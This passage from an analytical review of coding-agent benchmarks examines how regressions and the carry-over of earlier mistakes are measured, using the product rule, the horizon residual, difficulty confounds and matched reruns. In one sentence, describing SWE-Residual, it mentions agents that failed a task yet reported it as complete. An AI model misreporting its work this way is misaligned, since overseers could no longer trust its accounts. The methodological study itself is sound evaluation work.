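SlopCodeBench calls all tests from earlier requests "regression tests", including those that the agent's code has never passed. A strict failure can therefore mean that the agent has just broken something or that it never fixed an earlier failure. The isolated score leaves out all of these tests, which removes the inherited failures but also hides real regressions. In 38.5% of first failures in BOBA-Bench, the agent's code passed every new test and broke only earlier behaviour, so an isolated score would have counted these steps as successes.

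In the revised paper of May 2026, Orlanski and colleagues report that the best agent, GPT 5.5, passed 29 of the 196 requests (14.8%) strictly and 55 (28.1%) in isolation. It failed 141 requests on the new tests and another 26 only on old tests, so repeated counting explains only a small part of its low strict score. No agent passed every request of any problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest core score, 67.3%. Older summaries that mention 20 problems and a best result of 17.2% describe an earlier version of the benchmark.

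The isolated score also fell as the problems progressed, from roughly 26% at the first request to roughly 7% at the last. These figures are inferred from the core pass rate, which was 2.5 times the isolated rate at the first request and 5.4 times at the last. Repeated counting can't have caused the drop, because the isolated score ignores old tests. The later requests may have been harder in themselves, or the agents' earlier code may have made them harder to complete.

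Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard listed 34 runs in November 2026, and a different model led on each score. GPT-6 Astra had the best strict score at 16.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol the best isolated score at 32.1%, and Opus 5.5 the best core score at 74.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all the new tests on 63 requests but met the strict standard on only 28. The best strict result has improved by just three requests since the May paper.

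Snorkel AI describes a strict success as one where the request and all prior requests are solved. Read literally, this would give an agent no credit even after it repairs an old fault, but the paper's rule only requires all tests to pass at the current step. The leaderboard's figures for GPT 5.5 match the paper's, so the leaderboard probably uses the paper's rule.

BOBA-Bench's pass@1 depends only on the code after request 20, so an agent can fail earlier and still succeed if it repairs everything by then. Cuadron and Gupta estimate it from eight attempts at each chain, and it averages 51.4% across the ten agents. Strict pass@1 allows no failure at any point and averages 39.6%. The difference comes from chains that the agents broke and later repaired. On the first attempts, 1,697 of 2,800 chains broke at some request, and 360 of those passed every test by the end. The regression rate ranged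 from 23% to 43% of attempts.

These measures score each chain as a whole, so they don't count the same fault several times. But strict pass@1 gives a chain with one failure the same zero as a chain with ten, so it can't show whether the first failure led to others.

In FeatureArc, Wang and colleagues found that agents passed 62.7% of first stages but only 28.5% of whole features. Part of this drop comes from failures accumulating over an average of 3.6 stages. The stage gate can also count an old failure again, because its tests of existing behaviour are ones that pass on the reference code before and after the stage, and they may already have been failing on the agent's code.

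Passing the last stage gate is weak evidence that the whole feature works. Of the 273 runs that passed it, 69 failed the chain gate. The paper's totals imply that only 11 of those 69 had passed every stage gate, so the other 58 had failed an earlier stage, and the last stage's tests did not detect that the feature was still broken. Similarly, in BOBA-Bench, agents passed the new tests of request 20 in 84% to 94% of the chains they finished, yet 29% to 55% of finished chains still had an older test failing.

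### Why two benchmarks disagree about regressions

Cuadron and Gupta call regressions the most common kind of first failure, and 44% of first failures in their chains include one. Wang and colleagues call regressions uncommon and give rates of 7.3% and 3.3%. Most of this disagreement arises because the percentages have different denominators.

The BOBA-Bench figure is a share of failures. Even among failures, silent misses are more common than regressions, since 55.6% of first failures break nothing and fail only new tests. Regressions are the largest category only when a language model sorts the failures by cause, because this splits the silent misses among several causes, such as missed requirements and wrong logic, but keeps nearly all regressions in one category.

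The FeatureArc figures are shares of successful runs. Among runs in which every stage passed its new tests at the time, 7.3% ended with some of that new behaviour no longer working. Among runs whose final code passed all the new feature's tests, 3.3% (about 7 of 215) had broken something older than the feature. Both figures leave out the majority of runs, in which some of the new behaviour failed. For example, neither would count a run in which the agent got stage 2 wrong and then broke stage 1 while working on stage 3.

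The two benchmarks can be compared with a rough calculation. In BOBA-Bench, agents fail 3% to 6% of requests on chains without earlier failures, and a little under half of those failures include a regression, so about 2% of these requests result in a regression. FeatureArc tasks have an average of 2.6 stages after the first, so at the same rate about 5% of runs would break earlier behaviour, close to the rates Wang and colleagues found. Over 20 requests, about a third of chains would have a regression, which fits BOBA-Bench's regression rate.

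So agents may break working code at similar rates in the two benchmarks. Overall failure rates differ much more. Even when all earlier stages have passed, FeatureArc agents fail about 30% of stages. FeatureArc's stages are much larger, with a median of 426 changed source lines in the reference solution, compared with 73 changed lines for a BOBA-Bench request. Regressions look rare in FeatureArc partly because so many runs fail to deliver the new behaviour.

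Some of the difference may still be real. FeatureArc's two rates depend on the final code, so a regression that the agent has repaired doesn't count. Its agents can also look back at earlier specifications in their continuous conversation, which BOBA-Bench agents cannot do.

A BOBA-Bench chain from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, shows why this could matter. Request 8 was for three decorators (markers written above a function), each of which had to turn the function into a command even when used alone. GPT-5.6 did this correctly. Request 9 was for the three to work together on one function, but it did not mention using one alone.

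In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve. It found that the decorators had only just been added, in a change that it had in fact made itself, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote two of them, and they no longer worked on their own. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed. Across BOBA-Bench, about 85% of the regressions among first failures likewise broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain, and the nearest such request was typically three requests back. An agent that still had the specification for request 8 in its conversation might have avoided the mistake.

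Counting all regressions would make broken code look safer than it is in a comparison with sound code. Some of the broken code's tests already fail, so the agent has fewer left to break, and further damage to the behaviour they cover goes unrecorded. A fair comparison uses only the old tests that pass on both versions of the code before the agent starts.

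## How much failure to expect if mistakes did not spread

Some of the failures in a chain would have happened even if the earlier code had been correct, because every agent gets some requests wrong. Before blaming earlier mistakes for the rest, an evaluator has to estimate how many failures ordinary difficulty would have caused. Multiplying success rates gives this estimate for whole chains, but it leaves out everything after the first failure. Comparing requests that follow a pass with requests that follow a failure includes those later requests, but the gap in failure rates can be large even if no mistake spreads.

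### The product rule

The earlier figure of 41% for four repairs, each with an 80% chance of success from sound code, comes from a simple count. In 100 runs, the agent makes the first repair correctly in 80. It gets the second right in 80% of those, which leaves 64 runs, and the third and fourth repairs bring the number down to 51 and then 41. If *q*₁ is the chance of passing request 1, *q*₂ the chance of passing request 2 once request 1 has passed, and so on, the general rule is:

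*P*(expected) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

If mistakes did not spread, an agent that passes one request 90% of the time and the next 80% of the time should complete both 72% of the time. If every request has the same pass rate *p*, the agent should complete all *n* requests with probability *p*ⁿ, so small differences in *p* matter a great deal. At 95% per request, an agent should complete 20 requests 36% of the time, and its chance of completing every request falls below one half at the 14th. At 99%, it should complete 20 requests 82% of the time, and its chance stays above one half until the 69th.

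Peng and colleagues propose estimating each *q* by starting the agent separately at each request from a checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved state of the code, plus fixed rules for what earlier work the agent can see and how much time and computing it gets. The model and harness must be the same as in the full run.

### The horizon residual

The evaluator then lets the agent work through the whole chain and compares the two success rates. Peng and colleagues define the horizon residual as the natural logarithm of their ratio:

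*Γ* = ln( *P*(expected) / *P*(observed) )

Suppose the agent with four repairs completes all of them in only 10% of its full runs. The residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, which means the agent succeeded about a quarter as often as predicted from the separate repairs. A residual of zero means the prediction was right. A negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it learned something useful during the run or fixed an earlier error.

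The logarithm is useful because it turns the product into a sum. If *r*ᵢ is the chance of passing request *i* in the full run, again counting only runs in which every earlier request has passed, then:

*Γ* = ln(*q*₁/*r*₁) + ln(*q*₂/*r*₂) + … + ln(*q*ₙ/*r*ₙ)

In Peng and colleagues' illustration, the four terms are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. These correspond to success rates of about 65%, 49%, 44% and 72% in the full run, compared with 80% for each repair when it starts from a checkpoint. The third repair has the largest term, so an evaluator would investigate it first. But the term only shows where the problem appeared, and the cause may be in the first or second repair.

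The first term can serve as a check on the experiment. If requests arrive one at a time, the agent starts request 1 from the same code in both conditions, so the term should be close to zero. A clear difference suggests chance or an unequal setup, such as a larger budget for the separate runs.

The later terms need many runs. At the rates above, only 65 of 100 full runs would reach the second repair without a failure, 32 the third and 14 the fourth. For the residual as a whole, Peng and colleagues give an approximate variance, where *m*ᵢ is the number of runs from checkpoint *i* and *m*₀ the number of full runs:

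Var(*Γ*) ≈ Σ (1 − *q*ᵢ)/(*m*ᵢ*q*ᵢ) + (1 − *P*(observed))/(*m*₀*P*(observed))

With 50 runs of each kind, the four checkpoints together contribute 0.02 to the variance of the residual, and the full runs contribute 0.18. The 95% interval for the residual runs from about 0.5 to 2.3, so the agent may have fallen short by a factor of 1.7 to 10. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from having only about five successful full runs. The formula also assumes that all the runs are independent. When runs share tasks, Peng and colleagues recommend resampling whole tasks instead.

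### What the prediction assumes

The product gives the right expectation only under certain conditions:

- Every request has to pass, and a failed one stays failed. If the agent can come back and repair it, final success can exceed the product.
- The checkpoints have to form one possible path. An agent's valid solution to request 2 may be organised quite differently from the developers', and a success rate measured on the developers' code then describes a situation that the agent would never reach by itself.
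- The agent needs the same information and budget in both conditions. A reference state can give away part of the answer, for instance by showing how the developers divided up the work.
- The evaluator has to multiply the rates within each task first and average over tasks afterwards.

The last condition is easy to break by mistake, and the effect can be large. Suppose that half the tasks have a 95% success rate at each of four requests and the other half have 50%. The agent should complete 81% of the first group and 6% of the second, or 44% overall. But the average success rate per request is 72.5%, and raising that to the fourth power gives 28%. An evaluator who used this figure and then observed 35% would conclude that the agent had done better than expected when it had done worse.

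Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, prove the corresponding inequality for repeated attempts at a task. If the attempts share hidden conditions, such as the task's difficulty, the chance that all of them succeed is at least the average success rate raised to the power of the number of attempts. They suggest using the gap between the two figures as a quick test for such conditions.

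How the work is divided into requests also affects the residual. Peng and colleagues therefore want evaluators to fix the division and calculate the prediction before the full runs begin, then repeat the calculation for other reasonable divisions. If the residual is positive for some divisions and negative for others, evaluators should report the range and draw no conclusion about the residual's sign.

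Peng and colleagues found no study that had carried out the whole procedure. SWE-Milestone comes close. Agents scored about 80% or higher on milestones attempted separately and at most 38% when they continued on one codebase. But these scores are not success rates, as Cuadron and Gupta point out, so an evaluator cannot use them in the formula.

### What happens after the first failure

If success means that every request must pass, even a perfect estimate of the horizon residual would miss the carry-over effect. Both *q* and *r* count only runs in which all earlier requests passed, so nothing the agent does after its first failure affects them.

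A strict whole-chain score cannot reveal harm from a request that the agent failed, even if the agent works through to the end. In this respect, it is no better than the stopping rule of Shen and colleagues. A positive residual can still reveal harm from code that passed its tests, such as an awkward design or a fault that the tests did not cover.

In a two-state model, an agent's code is either sound or broken. The agent receives 20 requests and has a 5% chance of failing each one while its code is sound. After its first failure, the code stays broken because the agent never repairs anything, and the chance of failing each remaining request rises to 25%. The table compares this agent with one whose chance of failure is 5% whatever the state of its code, counting only new failures.

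| | No carry-over | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Chains without any failure | 36% | 36% |
| Failure rate at request 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Failure rate at request 10 | 5% | 12% |
| Failure rate at request 20 | 5% | 17% |
| Expected failed requests per chain | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Strict completion is 0.95²⁰ in both columns, because a chain without any failure never leaves the sound state. Request *k* arrives on sound code with probability 0.95ᵏ⁻¹. Summing over 20 requests gives, on average, 12.8 requests on sound code and 7.2 on broken code. The agent fails 5% of the former and 25% of the latter, for a total of about 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4 failed requests.

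Now suppose somebody repairs the code after every failure, before the next request. The expected number of failed requests drops from 2.4 to 1.0, but strict completion stays at 36%. An intervention that completely stopped mistakes from spreading would therefore seem useless if judged by strict completion alone.

For each of the ten agents in BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta calculated (1 − *h*)²⁰, where *h* is the rate at which chains with no failure so far had their first one. This predicted strict completion rates of 28.7% to 56.8%, and the actual rates on first attempts were 27.5% to 55.7%. The prediction was too high for every agent, by at most 2.9 percentage points. The largest error was for GPT-6 Astra, whose first-failure rate rose from 3.3% in the first five requests to 6.7% in the last five.

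A constant failure rate reproduces strict completion well, but that isn't evidence that mistakes stay contained. The rate *h* counts only first failures, and both agents in the table would fit the formula perfectly. The formula does not reproduce pass@1, which also depends on what the agents do after a failure.

If a failure did not affect later requests, the agents' first-failure rates would imply about 0.9 failed requests per chain. Cuadron and Gupta counted 4,787 failed requests in 2,800 chains, or 1.7 per chain. Carry-over would produce this excess, but so would a benchmark in which some chains are harder throughout than others. Difficulty clearly varies in BOBA-Bench. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed to complete 44 of the 280 chains, and all ten completed another 46. If the agents failed independently, we would expect fewer than one chain in each group.

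### Comparing success after a pass and after a failure

FeatureArc seems to offer a more direct measurement, because its agents continue after they fail. Wang and colleagues found that agents passed a later stage's new tests 70.2% of the time when they had passed the stage before, but only 22.6% of the time when they had failed it. The gap appeared for all ten agents. This difference of 47.6 points is not necessarily the carry-over effect.

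But a gap of this kind can arise when mistakes do not spread at all. Suppose that in half of 4,000 chains the agent passes each request 95% of the time, and in the other half 50% of the time, whatever happened before:

| | Passed request 1 | Of these, passed request 2 | Failed request 1 | Of these, passed request 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 easy chains | 1,900 | 1,805 | 100 | 95 |
| 2,000 hard chains | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
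| All chains | 2,900 | 2,305 (about 80%) | 1,100 | 595 (54%) |

Success on request 2 is about 25 percentage points lower after a failure on request 1, even though failing request 1 did not make request 2 any harder. The gap arises because hard chains make up 1,000 of the 1,100 chains that failed request 1 but only about a third of those that passed it.

The size of this false gap depends on how much the chains differ. If each chain has a fixed success rate, the gap equals the variance of those rates divided by *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is their average. FeatureArc's entire gap could appear without any carry-over if, for example, half the chains had a 77% chance of passing each stage and the other half had a 9% chance. Such extreme differences may be unlikely, but the two pass rates alone cannot rule them out.

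### The same problem in time-horizon data

Researchers studying how agents fail on longer tasks have run into the same difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human and records how often an agent succeeds at each length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, as the product rule predicts for twice as many requests. The proposal fitted METR's data well, which Ord saw as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

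He also noted in a footnote that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Mixing them would make the failure rate seem to fall as tasks get longer, because only the easier ones go long without a failure. In the half-easy, half-hard chains above, the first-failure rate falls from 27.5% at request 1 to about 8% at request 5 because most of the hard chains have failed by then. The loss of hard chains could also be offsetting a real rise in difficulty in BOBA-Bench, where the rate is roughly flat.

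Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), concluding that agents' failure rates fall during a task. Zhao argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the data cannot support this conclusion. Many curves that seem to show a falling rate are exactly what a mixture of tasks with different constant rates would produce. In a simulation of such a mixture, the usual fit gave a shape value of 0.53, where 1 means a constant rate and anything lower means a falling one.

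Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate of its own, and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should then equal the chance that a single run of a two-hour task succeeds. The first chance should be lower than the second if the failure rate falls during a task, and higher if it rises.

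Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the evidence favoured a rate that rises at least part of the time. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times.

A rising failure rate would be consistent with mistakes that build on one another, but also with tasks whose difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need. Zhao concludes that telling these apart requires observing the same task at several lengths. Coding benchmarks that grade a chain of requests after each one do this, so they are better suited than METR's data to distinguishing the two explanations, provided that they also repeat the runs.

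### What matching within a stage removes

Wang and colleagues controlled for one source of the false gap. For each later stage of each task, they split the ten agents by whether they had passed the previous stage. They then averaged each group's success rate across stages, giving every stage the same weight. They could do this for 109 of the 190 later stages. In the other 81, all ten agents had the same result on the previous stage, so there was no second group to compare.

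Within the same task and stage, agents passed 72.6% of the time after a pass and 29.0% after a failure. Both groups faced the same specification and tests, so a harder stage cannot explain the difference. Comparing agents this way narrowed the gap only from 47.6 to 43.6 points, which suggests that stage difficulty was not its main cause.

Agents still differ in overall ability after matching, so a stronger agent is more likely to pass both stages and a weaker one to fail both. But the agents' success rates on new tests ranged from 40.3% to 68.4% over all stages, and by the formula above, differences of that size would create a gap of only two or three points.

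The larger worry is that an agent may be much better at one task than another, for example because it knows a library that the feature relies on. An agent may also misunderstand the purpose of a feature at the first stage in one run but not in another, and then get the second stage wrong for the same reason, even if somebody has repaired the code in between. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the data cannot separate these differences from carry-over.

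Differences between runs could explain the whole matched gap only if the chance of success on a given stage varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 33 points. That is a large spread, so some of the gap is probably real carry-over. But the raw comparison can still be very inaccurate. Reruns from the developers' code suggest that about half of Claude Fable 5's 18-point gap in BOBA-Bench came from harder requests or selection.

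### What labels of inherited defects add

Wang and colleagues also looked for the causes of individual failures. Three language models read the record of each failed later stage, the hidden test results and the developers' patch. Each model judged whether a defect from an earlier stage had caused the failure wholly, partly or not at all, and the majority judgment became the label. By these labels, inherited defects contributed to 72.9% of failed later stages, as the whole cause in 47.1% and a partial cause in 25.9%.

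The labels seem to be applied consistently. The paper's first author labelled a sample without seeing the judge models' answers and agreed with them in all 90 cases where a comparison was possible. However, this check relied on one person who was involved in the study, and one of the three judges, Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also one of the agents tested.

The labels link failures to earlier mistakes, which pass rates cannot do. In the FeatureArc task with one command that starts a run and a second that also waits for it to finish, suppose the first command returns the wrong identifier. The second will then wait for the wrong run, and a careful reader can trace the failure back to that fault. In the example with easy and hard chains, each failure is separate, so a reader would find no such link. If the labels are even roughly right, mixed difficulty cannot fully explain FeatureArc's gap.

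A label records the cause of a failure that happened, not the chance of failing on sound code, so the labels do not measure the carry-over effect. An agent that failed because of an old defect might also have misread the new request. This is most obvious for the partly inherited failures, where fixing the old defect might not have been enough because something else was also wrong. The 47.1% is therefore the safer figure for failures that sound code would have prevented, though some of those could still have happened for another reason.

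The matched pass rates suggest an effect of similar size. Agents failed 71.0% of stages after a failure and 27.4% after a pass. If carry-over caused the whole difference, it would account for about 61% of the failures that followed a failed stage. This figure is not strictly comparable with the percentage from the labels, which also cover failures that followed a pass. To find out how many of these failures would have happened anyway, an evaluator has to rerun the same stages from sound code.

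## Repeating the same request on sound code and on broken code

An agent that fails a request after an earlier mistake might have failed it on sound code too. The most direct test is to give the same agent the same request on sound code and on broken code and compare how often it fails. ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone run a broad version of this test, in which the agent either keeps all its own code or starts every request from the developers' code. BOBA-Bench runs it only on requests that came right after a silent miss, and its result is the closest published estimate of the carry-over effect.

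### The procedure

1. Run the agent through the chain without feedback. After every request, save the code and a record of how much of the budget remains.
2. Grade each saved state and list the silent misses. A miss on the last request is no use, because no request follows it.
3. For each miss at request *k*, build a sound state for the same point in the chain, usually by applying the developers' patches for requests 1 to *k*. Leave the hidden tests out of it.
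4. Check the starting points. The sound state should pass the tests of request *k*, and the new tests of request *k*+1 should still fail on both states.
5. Issue request *k*+1 several times on each state, with the same wording, model, harness, settings and remaining budget.
6. Grade all the attempts with the same tests, and count an attempt as failed only if it fails a new test of request *k*+1.
7. Subtract the failure rates within each request, then average the differences.

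The checks in step 4 matter because code sometimes satisfies a request before anyone makes it. In a related experiment, Cuadron and Gupta tested each of eleven models at about 300 points in their chains. The next request's tests already passed at 34 to 61 of those points.

It is also easy to give a rerun the wrong time budget. BOBA-Bench allows two hours for running commands and tests across a whole chain, so an agent may have little time left by request 15. A rerun that starts with a fresh two hours has an advantage unrelated to the quality of the code.

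If *b*ᵢ is the share of failed attempts on the broken state after miss *i*, *s*ᵢ the share on the sound state, and *n* the number of misses, the estimate is:

*carry-over effect* = (1/*n*) × Σ (*b*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)

Subtracting the failure rate on sound code from the failure rate on broken code removes the effect of the request's difficulty, which the comparisons in the previous section could remove only in part. For example, if agents fail a request half the time on either version, both rates are 50% and the difference is zero. The average difference covers only the points where agents actually made mistakes, and a mistake at a randomly chosen point might do more or less harm.

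In code_search, the broken state would be the program that prints the wrong end positions. An agent starting from this program can fail the new JavaScript tests in two ways. It may write correct JavaScript support whose matches then pass through the faulty position code, or it may make a new mistake, such as copying the wrong convention into new code. Both count towards the carry-over effect. To separate them, an evaluator can correct the position code after the agent finishes and rerun the tests. If the tests now pass, the agent made no new mistake that they can detect.

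Fresh damage to older features needs a separate figure, again based only on old tests that pass on both states at the start.

*SWE-Residual* (2026) makes a similar comparison. It runs an agent on a task from a clean start and from the code left by another agent that failed the task but reported it as complete. The second agent isn't told about the failed attempt. This measures how well an agent copes with another agent's failed work on the same task, whereas the carry-over effect concerns how an agent's own mistake affects its next task.

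### Corrected code and the agent's own code in ChainSWE

Jin and colleagues tested seven models, each with three ways of handling a long conversation: keeping all of it, summarising the older part, or leaving file editing to helper agents. Each agent worked both on its own code and on corrected code, which contained the developers' fixes for all earlier bugs, with a new conversation for each bug.

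Agents fixed an average of 58.9% of bugs on corrected code and 36.5% on their own code. All 21 combinations did worse on their own code, with relative declines ranging from 29% for GPT-5.5 to 48% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first bug is a check on the setup because both conditions start it from the same code. The average fix rates for that bug were 55.4% and 55.8%, so the whole difference arose at later bugs.

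Whole-chain success barely changed. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains on corrected code and in 17.0% on their own code. The horizon residual is ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16, even though success per bug fell by more than a third. The residual is small because, as the previous section described, an agent that fails the first bug has already failed the chain, so harm to later bugs cannot lower its strict whole-chain score any further.

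Jin and colleagues also looked at individual failures on second and third bugs. In the runs that kept the full conversation text, they counted 663 such failures on the agents' own code. In 318 of them (48%), the same model had fixed the same bug from corrected code, and they attribute these failures to the accumulated code. The share was 43% for second bugs and 52% for third bugs. (Their success rates by position imply roughly 900 failures in these runs, so the 663 probably exclude some.)

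The 48% does not measure the share of failures that earlier mistakes caused, because an agent's results vary from run to run. Suppose an agent had a 50% chance of fixing any bug, whatever the state of the code. Half its failures would turn into passes on a single rerun, and this method would count all of them as failures caused by the earlier code. A fairer comparison also counts the bugs that the agent fixed on its own code but not on corrected code. If the state of the code made no difference, that number would be about equal to the number of bugs fixed only on corrected code.

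### How much of the ChainSWE gap is carry-over

Old failures probably account for much of the gap, because the tests of existing behaviour for bug 3 can include tests that the fix for bug 2 should have satisfied. In a chain from the dataclasses-jsonschema project, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to the second bug with a script that only reproduced it. The model fixed the third bug when it started from corrected code, but failed when it started from a program that still lacked the second fix, because several tests of existing behaviour failed. Those test failures count as inherited under the definition used here.

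The published averages give a rough idea of how strong this effect could be. On their own code, agents fixed the third bug in 21.9% of three-bug chains, and they fixed every bug in 17.0% of all chains. Most of the third bugs they fixed were therefore in chains with no failures. They fixed the second bug in 34.9% of chains, so at least 65% of chains had a failure before the third bug. After an earlier failure, agents therefore fixed the third bug at most about 12% of the time, even allowing for the few longer chains. When they started from corrected code, they fixed it 65% of the time.

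Some of that difference must come from harder chains, since the 12% covers only chains in which the agent had already failed. But one would also expect a drop this large if an unfixed bug often makes the next task impossible to pass.

Jin and colleagues sorted the 318 failures by what went wrong in the tests. In 40%, a test of existing behaviour failed. In 34%, the agent produced no usable patch or the test suite could not load. In the remaining 25%, the new bug's test was the only one that failed. Only this last group clearly fits the definition of carry-over. In one example from the amaranth project, GPT-5.5 changed two of the four files that the developers had changed to fix the first bug. It then edited the right file for the second bug, but that bug's test failed because it depended on the missing part of the first fix.

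The headline gap of 22.4 points also conflicts with the paper's appendix, which breaks the same success rates down by the older benchmark each bug came from. In those groups, the gap between corrected code and own code ranges from 2.0 to 9.9 points, so no average of them can produce the headline gap. A breakdown by the age of the bug gives gaps of 4.3 to 7.8 points. The corrected-code rates are close to the headline figure in both breakdowns, so the disagreement lies in the own-code results. A different scoring rule might explain it, but the paper describes both sets of figures as success per bug. The direction of the effect is the same in all of these results, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about three.

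Three features of the design may also widen the gap:

- **Selection.** As noted earlier, Jin and colleagues selected chains whose bugs are mostly easy from corrected code. Some of those bugs may be easy only because the developers' earlier fix provided something useful, such as a helper function.
- **Visible tests.** The corrected condition includes the developers' tests for earlier bugs as well as their fixes, so the agent can read and run them. In BOBA-Bench, such tests raised success by 4 to 5 points for two models. If the benefit were similar here, it would account for about a fifth of the headline gap.
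- **Hidden requirements.** Some tests demand behaviour that the bug reports never mention. The developers' fixes provide it in the corrected condition, but an agent on its own code may lack it through no fault of its own.

An evaluator could avoid the second problem by removing the developers' tests from the corrected code, as Cuadron and Gupta did. Hidden requirements are harder to deal with, because the agent's failure looks the same whether it overlooked a requirement or had no way of knowing about it.

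### SWE-Milestone's two protocols

The gap in SWE-Milestone is larger still. Agents scored about 80% or higher when they attempted each milestone separately, starting from the developers' code, but at most 38.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) when they worked on one continuously changing codebase. Peng and colleagues report that one agent's score on the scikit-learn project fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

The score combines recall, which is how much of the new behaviour works, and precision, which reflects how well the agent avoids breaking existing behaviour. An agent can therefore earn credit for a partly finished milestone, so a 42-point difference in score does not mean that the chance of failing a milestone rose by 42 points. The share of milestones that agents completed in full was much lower than the scores, at most 13.4% in the continuous setting.

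Deng and colleagues found that recall grew steadily over a continuous run, while precision levelled off. Agents kept adding features but did not keep the old ones working. This suggests that unrepaired damage to older behaviour explains a good part of the gap. Deng and colleagues also describe a snowball effect, in which early bugs spread along the dependencies between milestones and eventually stall later work. That would be carry-over, but the overall scores do not isolate its contribution.

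Resetting also changes several things at once. It removes the agent's faults, replaces its design and supplies every feature it failed to build. The comparison therefore measures the total loss, which is useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent work unattended for a long time. To attribute the loss to particular mistakes, an evaluator has to repeat individual requests.

### The same request after a silent miss

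Cuadron and Gupta collected silent misses at requests 1 to 19 from runs of five models. They issued the next request without telling the agent that anything was wrong, and counted only failures of the new request's own tests. For three of the models, they then had the same model attempt that request on the developers' code, twice for each state. Before every attempt, the developers' code passed the tests of the missed request and failed those of the next one.

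They also used a cruder control, the failure rate on requests that followed a pass at similar positions in the chain. The table compares both controls with the failure rate after a miss. The brackets show 95% intervals, which account for similarities among chains from the same project.

| Model | Failure after a silent miss | Failure on other requests, after a pass | Failure on the same requests, on the developers' code | Crude difference, in points | Matched difference, in points |
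|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 21.8% | 3.8% | 13.1% | 18.0 (8.3 to 28.8) | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 4.3% | 13.5% | 24.2 (13.1 to 32.1) | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 9.6% | 5.6% | 15.4 (7.3 to 23.5) | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

All three models failed more often on the broken code. The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 exclude zero. The interval for Fable 5 runs from slightly below zero to 20 points, so its result is compatible with no carry-over or with a larger effect than GPT-6 Astra's estimate. The simple average of the three matched differences is about 14 points.

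The crude difference is the sum of two parts:

*crude difference* = (broken code − developers' code, same requests) + (developers' code, these requests − other requests after a pass)

For Fable 5, the mistake accounts for 8.7 of the crude gap of 18.0. The other 9.3, about half, would have been there without the mistake, because the requests that followed its misses were harder or differed in some other way from those that followed its passes. For GPT-6 Astra, the mistake accounts for 15.0 and the differences between requests for 9.2. For Kimi K3, the corresponding figures are 19.4 and −4.0, so the crude comparison understated the harm.

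The correction also changes the order of the models. Kimi K3 had the smallest crude difference of the three but the largest matched difference. The matched intervals overlap, so this doesn't establish that Kimi K3 is more vulnerable to its own mistakes than the others, but it does show that evaluators should not rank agents by the crude difference. GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.2 have only crude differences, of 13.4 and 17.3 points, and the data don't show how much matching would change them.

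### How well matched the BOBA-Bench runs were

The two conditions differed in more than the state of the code. After a miss, the agent continued its old conversation, while the attempts on the developers' code started new ones. For Fable 5 and Kimi K3, the reasoning setting and the service used to run the model also differed. GPT-6 Astra used the same setting and service in both conditions, so its 15-point difference is the least confounded of the three. However, it was the only model not tested separately for the effect of a new conversation.

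The after-miss rates come from 470 misses by Fable 5, 130 by GPT-6 Astra and 836 by Kimi K3, whereas the matched control used 120, 130 and 256 developers' states, respectively. Where the counts differ, it is probably because several runs missed the same request and therefore shared one developers' state. Each state was attempted only twice, so the failure rate for any single request is very coarse and only the averages are informative.

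For two of the three models, the effect was larger when the next request did not touch the code of the missed one. The differences in those cases were 25.8 points for Fable 5, 21.4 for GPT-6 Astra and 14.0 for Kimi K3. This is puzzling, because the effect should shrink in those cases if the harm comes from building new code on top of faults. The intervals are very wide (5.7 to 51.5 points for Fable 5), and chance may explain the pattern. A missed request can also cause damage outside the code it was meant to change, for instance by breaking an import that many tests need. The harm may also come partly from something other than the fault, such as the old conversation. The matched comparison supports the claim that agents do worse after a miss than on the developers' code, but it doesn't show that the faulty lines are the cause.

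### Failure rises with the number of open faults

After the first miss in each chain, Cuadron and Gupta also counted how many failed requests were still unrepaired each time a new request arrived. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Open faults when the request arrives | Requests with a failed new test |
|---|---|
| None | 8% to 12% |
| One | 13% to 22% |
| Two | 28% to 39% |
| Three | 34% to 49% |
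| Four | 55% to 80% |
| Five or more | 67% to 93% |

An odds ratio summarises how much the odds of failing rise with each additional fault. The odds of failing are the chance of failing divided by the chance of passing, so a 10% failure rate means odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 2 would double those odds to 2 to 9, a failure rate of about 18%. The estimated odds ratios were 1.72 for GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.2, 2.20 for GPT-6 Astra, 2.28 for Fable 5 and 2.32 for Kimi K3.

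Cuadron and Gupta rightly call the progression descriptive. It doesn't show that each new fault doubles the odds of the next failure, because the number of open faults depends on how the agent has done so far. A request with five open faults beneath it comes late in the chain, from a run that has already failed at least five times. Such runs tend to be on harder projects.

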